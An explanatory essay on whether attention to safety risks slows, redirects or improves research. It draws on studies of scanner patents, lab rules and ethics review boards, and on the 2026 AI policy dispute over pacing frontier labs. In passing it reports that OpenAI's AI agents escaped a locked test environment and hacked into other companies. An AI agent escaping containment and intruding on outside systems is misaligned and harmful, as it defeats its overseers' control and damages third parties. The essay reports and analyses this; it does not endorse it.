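# Does attention to safety risks slow, redirect or improve a research field? Evidence from other sciences and the dispute over AI

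## What it means for a field to be slowed, redirected or improved

Experiments can injure participants or researchers, germs can escape from laboratories, and published methods that help doctors can also help poisoners. Universities, funders and governments have responded with ethics committees, safety inspections, conditions on grants and, occasionally, a moratorium (a temporary halt to one kind of work). Economists and sociologists of science study whether attention to these risks leads a field to produce less, move to other questions, or do better and safer work. The same question has become a political dispute in artificial intelligence (AI).

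On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for a law on frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the law would require risk assessments and independent audits, and would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had argued that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the large firms they supposedly restrain. He argued that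 a big lab with one family of models can absorb the fixed cost of an audit, but the makers of many small custom models cannot.

Amodei and Sacks are partly arguing about different things. Amodei would accept less speed in exchange for safer systems, while Sacks is mostly worried about who gets to build models and which kinds. A compulsory wait could have all the effects they predict: fewer new models in a year, safer models, and fewer models from small firms.

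### Rate, direction and quality

The rate of research is how much a field produces, usually measured in papers, clinical trials or patents, and sometimes per unit of funding. Its direction is the choice of questions, materials and methods. Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023), in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, note that economists have studied direction much less than rate, and that its definition varies with context. Some researchers compare the wording of abstracts to see how far a laboratory has moved from its earlier work. Others look at inputs, such as experimental materials.

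Quality is how reliable, useful and safe a field's results and methods are. Economists sometimes include quality when they measure the rate at which a field produces results, by giving more weight to highly cited papers. Here it is better to keep quality and rate separate, because one can rise while the other falls.

A hypothetical field runs 100 experiments a year, and 60 of them give the same result when repeated. A new rule then requires larger groups of participants and an outside check of each plan. Experiments now cost more, so the field runs only 80 a year, a fifth fewer, but 68 of them hold up. The share of sound results has risen from 60 to 85 percent, and the field produces eight more of them a year. If the share had risen only to 70 percent, the field would have produced 56 sound results, four fewer than before, even though a reader could trust the average paper more. The number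 of experiments falls by a fifth in both cases, so that figure alone is not enough to judge whether the field gained or lost sound results. The rule may also redirect the field, because large groups are hard to recruit for rare diseases and some scientists would probably turn to common ones.

### Four kinds of pressure

People who say that "safety" is holding back or helping a field may mean any of four things: talk about danger, voluntary restraint, loss of funding, or binding rules. Each works through different people and motives.

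Public attention to a safety risk can change research without any new law. In October 2009 a medical centre in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during brain scans by computed tomography (CT), a form of X-ray imaging, and the press covered the story heavily. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) sorts patents for radiation-based diagnostic devices into those that dealt with safety (shielding, dose control, detection of malfunctions) and the rest, and finds that safety patenting rose by over 100 percent relative to the other patents after the scandal. Manufacturers of these devices also submitted more new devices to the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), than makers of comparison devices did.

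So emphasis on risk redirected this industry and does not seem to have shrunk it. The result may not hold in other fields, for two reasons. First, hospitals were willing to pay for safer scanners, which gave firms a reason to invent them, but a university scientist studying a virus usually has no such customer. Second, in the study's model, total invention is likely to grow only where existing products are much less safe than science allows. Where little room for improvement remains, the loss of riskier projects outweighs the gain in safer ones.

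Talk can also deter researchers from permitted work because they fear controversy, delay or punishment, which is called a chilling effect. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "hard" censorship, in which an authority uses its power to stop the spread of an idea, from "soft" censorship, which relies on ostracism, damage to reputation or the threat of either. Soft censorship can occur without any rule and often leads scientists to censor themselves.

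Voluntary restraint is different because the people who hold back choose when and by how much. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. A company can choose to delay when it hurts least, and its rivals need not follow. How much a voluntary delay hurts a company is therefore a poor guide to how much a compulsory one would, since a compulsory delay would also catch firms at bad moments but would hold their competitors to the same terms.

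When a funder withdraws, the work stays legal and anyone with other money can continue it. Withdrawal may stop a university laboratory that depends on government grants but have little effect on a rich company. Binding rules, backed by penalties, also constrain people who would not comply voluntarily, but they add paperwork, training and delays. They can also encourage research, because a scientist who knows exactly what the law permits may take up work that vague disapproval had made too risky for a career.

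For these reasons, evidence about one kind of pressure is weak evidence about another. A legislator can learn little about a statute from a moratorium that scientists imposed on themselves and later lifted. Similarly, a harmless inspection regime does not prove that public alarm is harmless.

### What researchers measure

Most studies count papers, largely because the records go back decades and are easy to search. But papers vary in how much knowledge they add. Scientists can spread one result over three papers, or spend four years on a single paper that matters more than forty others. Papers also tend to appear a year or more after the work behind them, so a count from the first year after a rule takes effect mostly reflects earlier research. Counts also miss results that companies keep to themselves. Weighting papers by citations helps a little, but citations follow attention, which wrong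 results can also attract.

Dividing the number of papers by funding corrects for a growing budget, but papers per dollar can fall during a boom even if nobody has tightened any rules. Extra funding rarely produces as many papers per dollar as earlier funding did, and a new laboratory needs years before it publishes much.

Patents are sorted into detailed classes, which let Galasso and Luo distinguish a shift towards safety from general growth. But patents leave out most basic science and inventions that firms keep secret. Some researchers instead count the authors who appear in a field's journals for the first time and those who stop appearing. This shows movement of people that a total would hide, but an author may stop appearing because of retirement, a change of job or frustration with paperwork, and the count misses students who considered the field and chose another.

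Approval times measure delay directly. In the *Online Appendices* to the scanner study, Galasso and Luo (2020) show that the FDA took substantially longer to approve radiation devices after the scandal, relative to comparison devices, so this case involved more than talk. But approval times leave out applications that were never filed. If a rule deters difficult projects, the average wait can get shorter while the field loses its most ambitious work.

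Surveys are often the only way to learn about research that somebody considered and dropped. But respondents have to guess what would have happened otherwise, and their guesses can differ from measured output. A fifth of the scientists in one survey thought safety rules had hurt their productivity, while Galasso and colleagues found no significant fall in publications when the University of California tightened its safety rules. A survey can also measure something related to dropped research without measuring how much was dropped. Clark and colleagues cite evidence that nearly all US scientists keep quiet about some of their empirical beliefs, but this does not show how many experiments were never run.

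None of these measures captures the harm that a rule prevents. Suppose that a kind of laboratory work has a 2 percent chance of a fatal accident each year, and that a new rule halves the chance to 1 percent. The chance of ten years with no deaths is about 82 percent without the rule and 90 percent with it, so the record would probably show no deaths either way. The problem is worse for rarer and larger disasters. The forms, delays and missing papers, however, can be counted. Some of the harm a rule does is just as hard to see as the harm it prevents, since nobody can list the cures that discouraged researchers would have found.

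### Comparing changes

Counting papers before and after a rule is not enough to show the rule's effect, because fields grow and shrink for many reasons. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the group under the rule with the change in a similar group outside it. In *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) call it arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design, meaning a design for cases where nobody assigned the rule at random.

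Suppose that a regulated group of laboratories published 100 papers in the year before a rule and 110 in the year after. On its own that looks like growth. A comparison group went from 100 to 130 in the same period. The calculation is

(110 − 100) − (130 − 100) = 10 − 30 = −20.

The regulated group's output rose to 110 papers, but without the rule it would have reached an estimated 130. A rule can therefore reduce a group's output, in this case by an estimated 20 papers or about 15 percent, even while that output grows.

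This method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the rule, the average output of both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups can start at different levels. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that regulators may even have picked the regulated group because it was unusual, so long as whatever made it unusual did not also alter its growth. The rule must also not affect the comparison group or change behaviour before it takes effect. The main concern behind this last condition is that people may react to the news that a rule is coming. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025) point out in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* that the condition can otherwise sound trivial, since causes come before their effects.

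Different histories can lie behind the same four figures:

| What happened | Regulated group, had there been no rule | Comparison group, had there been no rule | True effect on the regulated group in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends were parallel | 100 to 130 | 100 to 130 | −20 |
| A new instrument set off a boom in the comparison group only | 100 to 110 | 100 to 130 | 0 |
| Authors of ten papers moved to the comparison group to escape the rule | 100 to 120 | 100 to 120 | −10 |
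| Authors hurried ten papers into print before the rule began | 90 to 120 | 100 to 130 | −10 |

In every row, the regulated group grows from 100 papers to 110 and the comparison group from 100 to 130, so an observer calculates an effect of −20. Where authors moved from the regulated group to the comparison group, the rule redirected research without changing its total rate, because the comparison group gained the ten papers that the regulated group lost.

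Researchers usually defend the assumption by showing that the two groups moved together in earlier years, which is reassuring but not proof. Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often have too little data to detect a divergence that matters, and a shock that arrives with the rule would not show up in earlier years. A more cautious approach is to assume that the groups could have drifted apart after the rule by as much as they ever did before it. If the largest earlier drift was five papers, the estimate of −20 becomes a range from −25 to −15. The usual margins of error also assume many separately regulated groups, but a moratorium is often a single event affecting one field in one country.

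Studies of safety rules often face two difficulties. The first is that rules tend to follow scandals, which change behaviour by themselves. CT manufacturers began inventing safer scanners after bad publicity. If Congress had passed a strict law on scanners in the same month, anyone making a simple comparison would have credited the law with the whole change. At the University of California, a fatal laboratory fire brought fear of prosecution and stricter rules at almost the same time, and Galasso and colleagues concede that they can measure only the joint effect. The second difficulty is that a scandal can also affect the comparison group. Galasso and Luo caution that the publicity about CT scanners may have reduced other radiation patents, which would exaggerate the rise in safety patents. They checked that the rise persisted when they used comparison patents that the scandal was less likely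 to have affected.

Changes in funding also make a rule's effect hard to measure. A frightening event often leads a government both to restrict a field and to spend more on it. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the United States tightened its rules on handling dangerous pathogens and sharply increased funding for research on them. If a rule prevents 20 papers a year and new grants add 30, the total rises by ten and the rule looks harmless or even helpful. Comparing the field with an unregulated one helps only if both budgets grew in the same way, and fields that escape the rules usually don't get the new money either.

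## Four views of what attention to risk does to AI research

People who build AI or write about it hold at least four views of how concern about its dangers affects research. Some think that this concern slows the field down. Others think that it draws attention away from more pressing harms, that it makes the research better, or that it has sped AI up. Some people hold two of these views at once.

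Many of the latest statements respond to two events of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI in a public post of "gambling with our lives". The post had drawn 172 million views by the time Mok published *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026).

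### Fear slows research

Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain and Coursera, told Bloomberg TV in September 2026 that warnings of human extinction are "much more science fiction than science". He believes that AI companies stoke these fears to win publicity and shape regulation, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). In December 2023, he had already told a US Senate forum that large companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" against newcomers. In *The psychology of AI doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, Ng wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors. Those competitors include developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify.

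Small developers would suffer most because safety rules tend to have fixed costs. A compulsory $2 million audit, for example, would add 0.2 percent to the cost of a company's $1 billion training run, but 40 percent to the cost of a start-up's $5 million run, and the start-up might drop the project. David Sacks used this argument against Amodei's plan. In October 2025 he had already accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win favourable rules, and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

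SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, would have exempted small developers by applying only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet picture collection, thought it would still hurt academics. In *Fortune* that August, she objected that the bill could make a model's original developer answerable for what others did with altered copies, and that it required developers to be able to shut a model down. She feared that companies would then stop releasing large models openly, and that university researchers, who cannot afford to train their own, would lose the models they study. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so her prediction was not tested.

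In July 2026, supporters of open models published an open letter that Anthropic did not sign. Willison (2026) quotes the company's reply that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". But Li's objection applies to any rule that makes releasing a model legally risky, not only to a ban.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI and now runs AMI Labs, thinks that talk of AI risk does damage even when it doesn't lead to rules. When chief executives say that AI could kill everyone, he told the reporter Emily Forlini, it is "incredibly destructive for everybody" and "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he also says that fear leads safety-minded staff at the labs to make poor decisions. Forlini cites reports that some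 employees of AI companies and of Britain's AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off because they feared what their work might do. This also harms research, though probably only slightly.

Axios reports that US labs and policymakers also fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in September 2026 that a country still catching up is in a quite different position from a leader adjusting its speed, and that Korea did not have the luxury of slowing down. Bae also urged caution about unlimited acceleration, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güney Kore Bilim Bakanı Bae*. This part of the argument is mostly about where research happens. If American labs slowed while Korean and Chinese labs did not, the United States would lose ground, but the world might do nearly as much AI research as before.

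This argument holds only if alarm leads to rules or reluctance, and if these do more harm than good. The second condition is much easier to accept if the danger is tiny, as Ng thinks it is. He told the Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century was roughly one in 10 million.

Ng, LeCun and Li mostly offer predictions. Alarm about AI has grown during what Axios calls the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, so it has not scared off investors in general. Without that alarm, the boom might still have been larger or spread over more firms. Ng and LeCun also have businesses that may gain from light regulation, just as the large labs may gain from heavy regulation. A reader who discounts one side's claims because of its interests should discount the other's too.

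### Talk of extinction diverts attention

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI companies use talk of existential risk as a defence. An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its whole future. According to Kayser-Bril, talk of such a risk makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor, and suggests that only the makers of these powerful systems can keep them in check. Cigarette companies in the 1950s used a different defence, responding to evidence of harm by asking for more research.

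He supports this with a sequence of events. US and European documents on AI risk from 2016 and 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed that May. Moments later, she praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. Within months she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act, which was then under negotiation.

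The order of events fits the theory, but von der Leyen may have had other reasons, such as ordinary lobbying or worry about European competitiveness. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the companies agreed on a plan, and thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked. Constantin points out that the Act's list of systemic risks puts disinformation and major accidents in the same paragraph as loss of control over AI. European legislators therefore seem to have covered both kinds of risk in the text, but that doesn't settle how regulators will divide their staff and money between them.

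Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, worry about a different diversion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. If so, limiting powerful models to a few trusted companies would be a mistake, because it would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a small number of systems whose failure would affect everyone. They would rather put the effort into defences that help against many kinds of misuse. Their claim concerns adoption, so rapid technical progress in 2026 does not refute it. Some adoption has been quick, though. Axios reports that by June, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code.

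The diversion may also change how people see today's products, so that talk of danger itself leads to unsafe use. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) argues that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within six to ten years are likely to overrate current systems and trust fragile software with decisions it cannot handle. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person.

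Some opponents of regulation make the same complaint. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He said this before the advances of 2026, which make "proven wrong" hard to defend. Krishnan and Kayser-Bril want nearly opposite things. Kayser-Bril would like regulators to deal with harms that have already occurred, while Krishnan was answering people who wanted more regulation.

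#### What AI researchers worry about

If extinction dominates the public debate but few researchers rank it as their top concern, that is at least a sign of a mismatch. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey that the research team believes is the largest of its kind. The team emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from a list of people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. Over a month in the summer of 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. After removing those who had not given consent, the team analysed 4,260 responses. The published response rate of 7.6 percent includes everyone who started the survey, but the analysed responses came from only 4.3 percent of the people invited.

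One question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Only 3.4 percent of the answers, or about 126, concerned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Another category, alignment and control, covered whether AI systems will do what people intend and stay under their control, and it accounted for 4.0 percent. Karanam, who did most of the coding, therefore warns in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure is not the full story. Together the two categories cover at most 7.4 percent of answers, since an answer could count in both.

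These figures support the critics less than they first appear to. No worry dominated, and some of the present harms that extinction talk supposedly crowds out did hardly better, with bias at 4.5 percent, privacy at 4.0 and inequality at 3.8. The sample leans towards universities and research organisations, where 77 percent of respondents worked, and the team acknowledges that people with strong opinions may have been keener to reply. The answers date from mid-2024, two years before AI agents broke out of a test and into other companies.

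An earlier survey, by the research group AI Impacts, gave a very different impression. It asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and half answered 5 percent or more. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed a doomer's outlook. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part and called such vague scenarios a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that the question deserved at least one survey and that different concerns together make a general case for care.

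The two results can both be right, because someone may put the chance of disaster at 5 percent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. A survey that asks only for each person's greatest worry misses a lesser worry that many of them share, while people asked for a probability may give a number for something they rarely think about.

Neither survey tests whether attention to one risk takes attention from another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments and found that reading about existential risk did not reduce people's concern about immediate harms. In the resignation post, Coxon also disputes the idea that the fear is a sales technique, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" and adding that many executives tone down their fears when they talk to the press. But even sincere fear can divert a field. The effect on research depends on whether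 money and people move, and we can't learn that from whether executives are sincere.

### Safety strengthens the field

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has argued for years that safety is part of ordinary competence in AI. He compares it to civil engineering, where making sure bridges stay up is part of the job rather than a special branch of the subject. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he also warned that a field that neglects its risks may lose its benefits, citing nuclear power, whose benefits shrank after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

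The July break-in was a small test of this. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it forced the company to pause its model training. An accident can evidently slow research without regulators intervening. But the break-in did not visibly shrink the industry, and the comparison with nuclear power is imperfect because reactors also suffered from rising costs that had little to do with accidents. The case for prevention is probably strongest for accidents much worse than this one.

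LeCun agrees with more of this than one would expect. He told Forlini that the agents were supposed to be in closed test environments, and that these were "leaky and horribly designed". In Seoul in October, he said that developing AI is safer than making jet aircraft, given proper safety standards (Park 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*, in Korean). He too treats safety as good engineering, but he disagrees with Russell about whether ordinary engineering will be enough and whether talk of extinction helps anyone do it.

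On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may need more time, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, but they ask the US government to back joint work with other countries on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

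*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text. One early tally, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, estimated that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. Senior people signed at a higher rate, but these figures don't show what the employees who didn't sign think.

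Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab gains by going faster whatever its rivals do, yet all of them may prefer that everyone go slower. If that is right, labs will spend too little time on safety even when their staff want to spend more, and an enforceable agreement could make them all better off. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety similarly wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

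None of this quite amounts to saying that safety makes research better. Most signatories argue for an option to trade speed for control, so they accept the first view's claim that restraint slows research and differ from it on whether that would be bad. Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that labs invest less in safety than their own interests require. He thinks that if they moved staff and computing power into it, raw capabilities might advance a little more slowly but customers would adopt and buy more AI. This is a claim about quality, which sales figures could eventually support or undermine.

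Some supporters of the comparison with bridges point out a weakness in it. Civil engineers can calculate what load a bridge will bear. One signatory from Google DeepMind writes that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of AI catastrophe, thinks the letter is too mild for the same reason. He argues that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed over whether its chance of disaster was 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. Russell's argument is about what a mature field should do, but Soares doubts that AI is mature enough to do it. If Soares is right, a competent field would build less for now.

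### Worry about AI sped it up

Ng and Sacks think that fear of AI slows its development. Some people who share the fear think it has sped AI up. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and has warned of AI catastrophe since the 2000s, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind find funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

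Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, makes the most detailed case. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) traces how alignment researchers, whose stated aim is to make AI systems do what people intend, came to advance capabilities at all three leading labs. At OpenAI, Amodei led the scaling up of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety research needed models capable enough to discuss human values. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019, persuaded sceptics there to take language models seriously, and started work on DeepMind's first large language model. Amodei and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic, whose first paper presented a general assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo finds this absurd, because the team had to build the assistant before there was anything to align.

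The safety researchers also contributed a method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Researchers had hoped that RLHF would be a first step towards supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. It also turned models that only continued a text into assistants that followed instructions. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 brought many billions of dollars into AI.

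Irving, who later joined Britain's AI Security Institute, concedes in a passage that Ngo quotes that technical safety work in labs "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate ...". He hoped that the safety benefit would outweigh the speedup.

Paul Christiano, who did much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, thinks that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if its developers had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo doubts this, because OpenAI's testers preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a much larger one trained without it. Beth Barnes, another researcher, replied to Ngo that this comparison probably overstates the benefit of RLHF, because the small model had been trained to please such testers.

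Christiano's other, more general defence is that if people hold back from easy improvements, the unused potential (an "overhang") builds up until somebody releases it all at once. Suppose no one will have enough chips for some dangerous system before 2030, however good the software gets. Discovering a better training method in 2022 instead of 2026 would then leave that date unchanged and give researchers four more years to study weaker systems. But if the early discovery also attracts investors who pay for more chip factories, the dangerous system might arrive in 2028. Ngo believes something like this happened. He complains that safety researchers each defended speeding up their own part of AI by assuming that some other part would limit overall progress, until they had found reasons to speed up nearly all of it.

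Ngo's history does not show how much time the field gained. He rejects the claim, which he attributes to the journalist Karen Hao, that large language models could have come only from OpenAI, because falling computing costs would eventually have led others to build them. The record also favours his conclusion, because historians can easily find the scaling projects but will miss most of the ideas that worried people kept to themselves. Ngo does mention that MIRI kept its research private by default so as not to advance capabilities, and he credits Anthropic with not releasing its model Claude before ChatGPT came out. A commenter from another research group replied to him that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". The commenter said that in early 2023 the group's members had thought of several ways to make language models more capable, wrote nothing about them, and later struggled to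 keep staff and find funding.

Ngo's account is compatible with Ng's. Worry about risk may have motivated insiders to build large models early, and may now lead to rules that make it harder for outsiders to do the same. Research could speed up at a few rich companies and slow down elsewhere, and a count of the field's total output would show only the net change.

### Questions that evidence could settle

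Some of the disagreement is about the danger itself, which studies of papers or patents won't resolve. In a world of 8 billion people, Ng's one-in-10-million chance of extinction works out to 800 expected deaths over a century, while a 5 percent chance works out to 400 million. People whose estimates differ that much could agree on every effect of a safety rule and still disagree about whether to pass it.

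They also make claims about research that economists can test, at least in other sciences, where ethics committees, pathogen laws and laboratory inspections have existed long enough to study. If Ng and Li are right, costly safety rules should reduce output, and small laboratories should lose more than large ones. If output fell, Russell could still answer that the remaining work was sounder, but if accidents did not fall too, that would count against his view.

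LeCun's complaint about frightening talk raises the possibility that scientists censor themselves. If he is right, we would expect them to drop permitted work after a public controversy, even where no law has changed. People may also feel pressure not to express alarm. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names, possibly because expressing alarm can be awkward while working at a company that sells AI.

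People who fear losing ground to China expect restrictions to send researchers and projects abroad, while Kayser-Bril and van Erven expect attention to shift between topics. Only a study that follows the same people or laboratories over time can distinguish either kind of movement from a loss of research.

Russell and Ngo both expect safety demands to produce methods that work better. Russell sees this as the goal, while Ngo sees it as the origin of the problem, because a technique that makes a model more obedient also makes it more useful and brings in money for the next model. Evidence that safety work improves a field's methods would therefore support both views, but it would not show whether the improvement made AI safer on balance.

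Research on AI safety has grown quickly, but so has nearly everything else in the field. Measuring the effect of concern about risk would require a comparison group of similar researchers who never encountered it. Such a group is hard to find because the same few companies issue the warnings, develop the safety methods and train the largest models.

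## Does ethics review of research on people cost more than it protects?

From 1932 to 1972, doctors of the US Public Health Service followed several hundred Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see what the disease did when left untreated. They told the men they were treating them for "bad blood" and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. A reporter exposed the study in 1972, and two years later Congress passed the National Research Act. Since then, institutions that want federal money for research on people have needed an ethics review board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* (White, 2020) traces the longer history from the Nuremberg Code of 1947 to the Belmont Report of 1978, whose principles US boards still apply.

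In 1966, before the Tuskegee scandal, US health officials introduced ethics review for research they funded. Yet in 1969 a government panel considered the Tuskegee study and let it continue. The existence of a committee is therefore weak evidence that participants are protected, and the case for review boards depends on what they do in practice.

### One study's route to approval

StrokeNet is a network of US hospitals that runs stroke trials with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Ten years of Central IRB review for an NIH-funded large clinical trial* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes how a study passes through the network's central institutional review board (IRB).

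The lead researchers first write a protocol (the full plan of the study) and a model consent form for patients. A study that poses no more than minimal risk may qualify for expedited review by one or two board members. A riskier study goes to a meeting of the whole board. Federal rules require the board to have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. The members must determine that the researchers have minimised the risks and will select participants fairly, that the benefits justify the remaining risks, and that people can give informed consent. They usually send the application back with questions, and the researchers revise it.

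Once the central board has approved the protocol, each hospital needs its own approval to take part. The hospital signs a reliance agreement, accepting the central board's decisions, and sends in details of its staff and local practices. Researchers must return to the board whenever they change the protocol and must report injuries, complaints and serious departures from it.

### What approval costs

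At ten large boards of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), review took an average of 112 days for a sample of 277 protocols. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) reports an average of 77 days in the Australian state of New South Wales in 2012. The committees had the applications for 45 of those days, and the researchers had them for the other 32, presumably to answer the committees' comments.

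More recent figures vary widely between institutions. Mount Sinai's *IRB Quarter 1 (Q1) Dashboard* (2025) gives a median of 71 days for full-board reviews at the New York hospital and medical school. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) shows three quarters of full-board reviews finished within 41 days. The two institutions may count days differently and probably review different mixes of studies, but they work under the same federal rules, so the law alone is unlikely to explain the gap. In *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (2026), Joshua Pearce, an engineer who wants dying patients to have more say over research risks, cites an experiment called Real-Time IRB that cut the wait from 63 days to 18.8. He takes this as proof that boards cause delay and could remove much of it.

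The burden is clearest when many boards review the same protocol. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) kept records while they sought approval for an observational study at 43 VA primary care clinics. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, but staff still spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on board approvals alone. That is more than two years of full-time work for one person, or about 109 hours per clinic.

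The boards also disagreed about how much review the study needed. One exempted it from review, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took from 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286. About three quarters of the sites asked for at least one resubmission, mostly to change the wording of the consent form, while only 12 percent wanted any change of procedure or substance. Two boards insisted on provisions that increased the risk to participants.

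This was a single study, and the researchers who recorded the delays were also the ones delayed. But every board reviewed the same protocol, so differences between studies cannot explain why one board let it through with little scrutiny and another refused it. Silberman and Kahn (2011) surveyed the wider evidence in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* and judged that local review was likely to be burdensome in only one case, research at several centres.

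### One board instead of many

The obvious remedy is to let one board decide for every site. The National Cancer Institute set up a central board for its large treatment trials in 2001. The NIH has required a single board for most of the multi-site studies it funds since January 2018, and the requirement spread to other federally funded research in 2020. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed a similar rule for the trials the agency regulates, including drug companies' trials. The rule had not taken effect by July 2026, when Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) listed a single-board rule only as a potential future step.

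In early results, hospitals that used the cancer institute's board finished their local review about 34 days sooner and saved about six hours of research staff time, according to Technology Networks' *Centralized Review Process Markedly Expedites Approval of Cancer Clinical Trials*. Each initial review cost $717 less, but the institute still bore a net cost of $55,000 a month for running the board. The board would have needed about 77 more initial reviews a month to break even, assuming the extra reviews cost it nothing.

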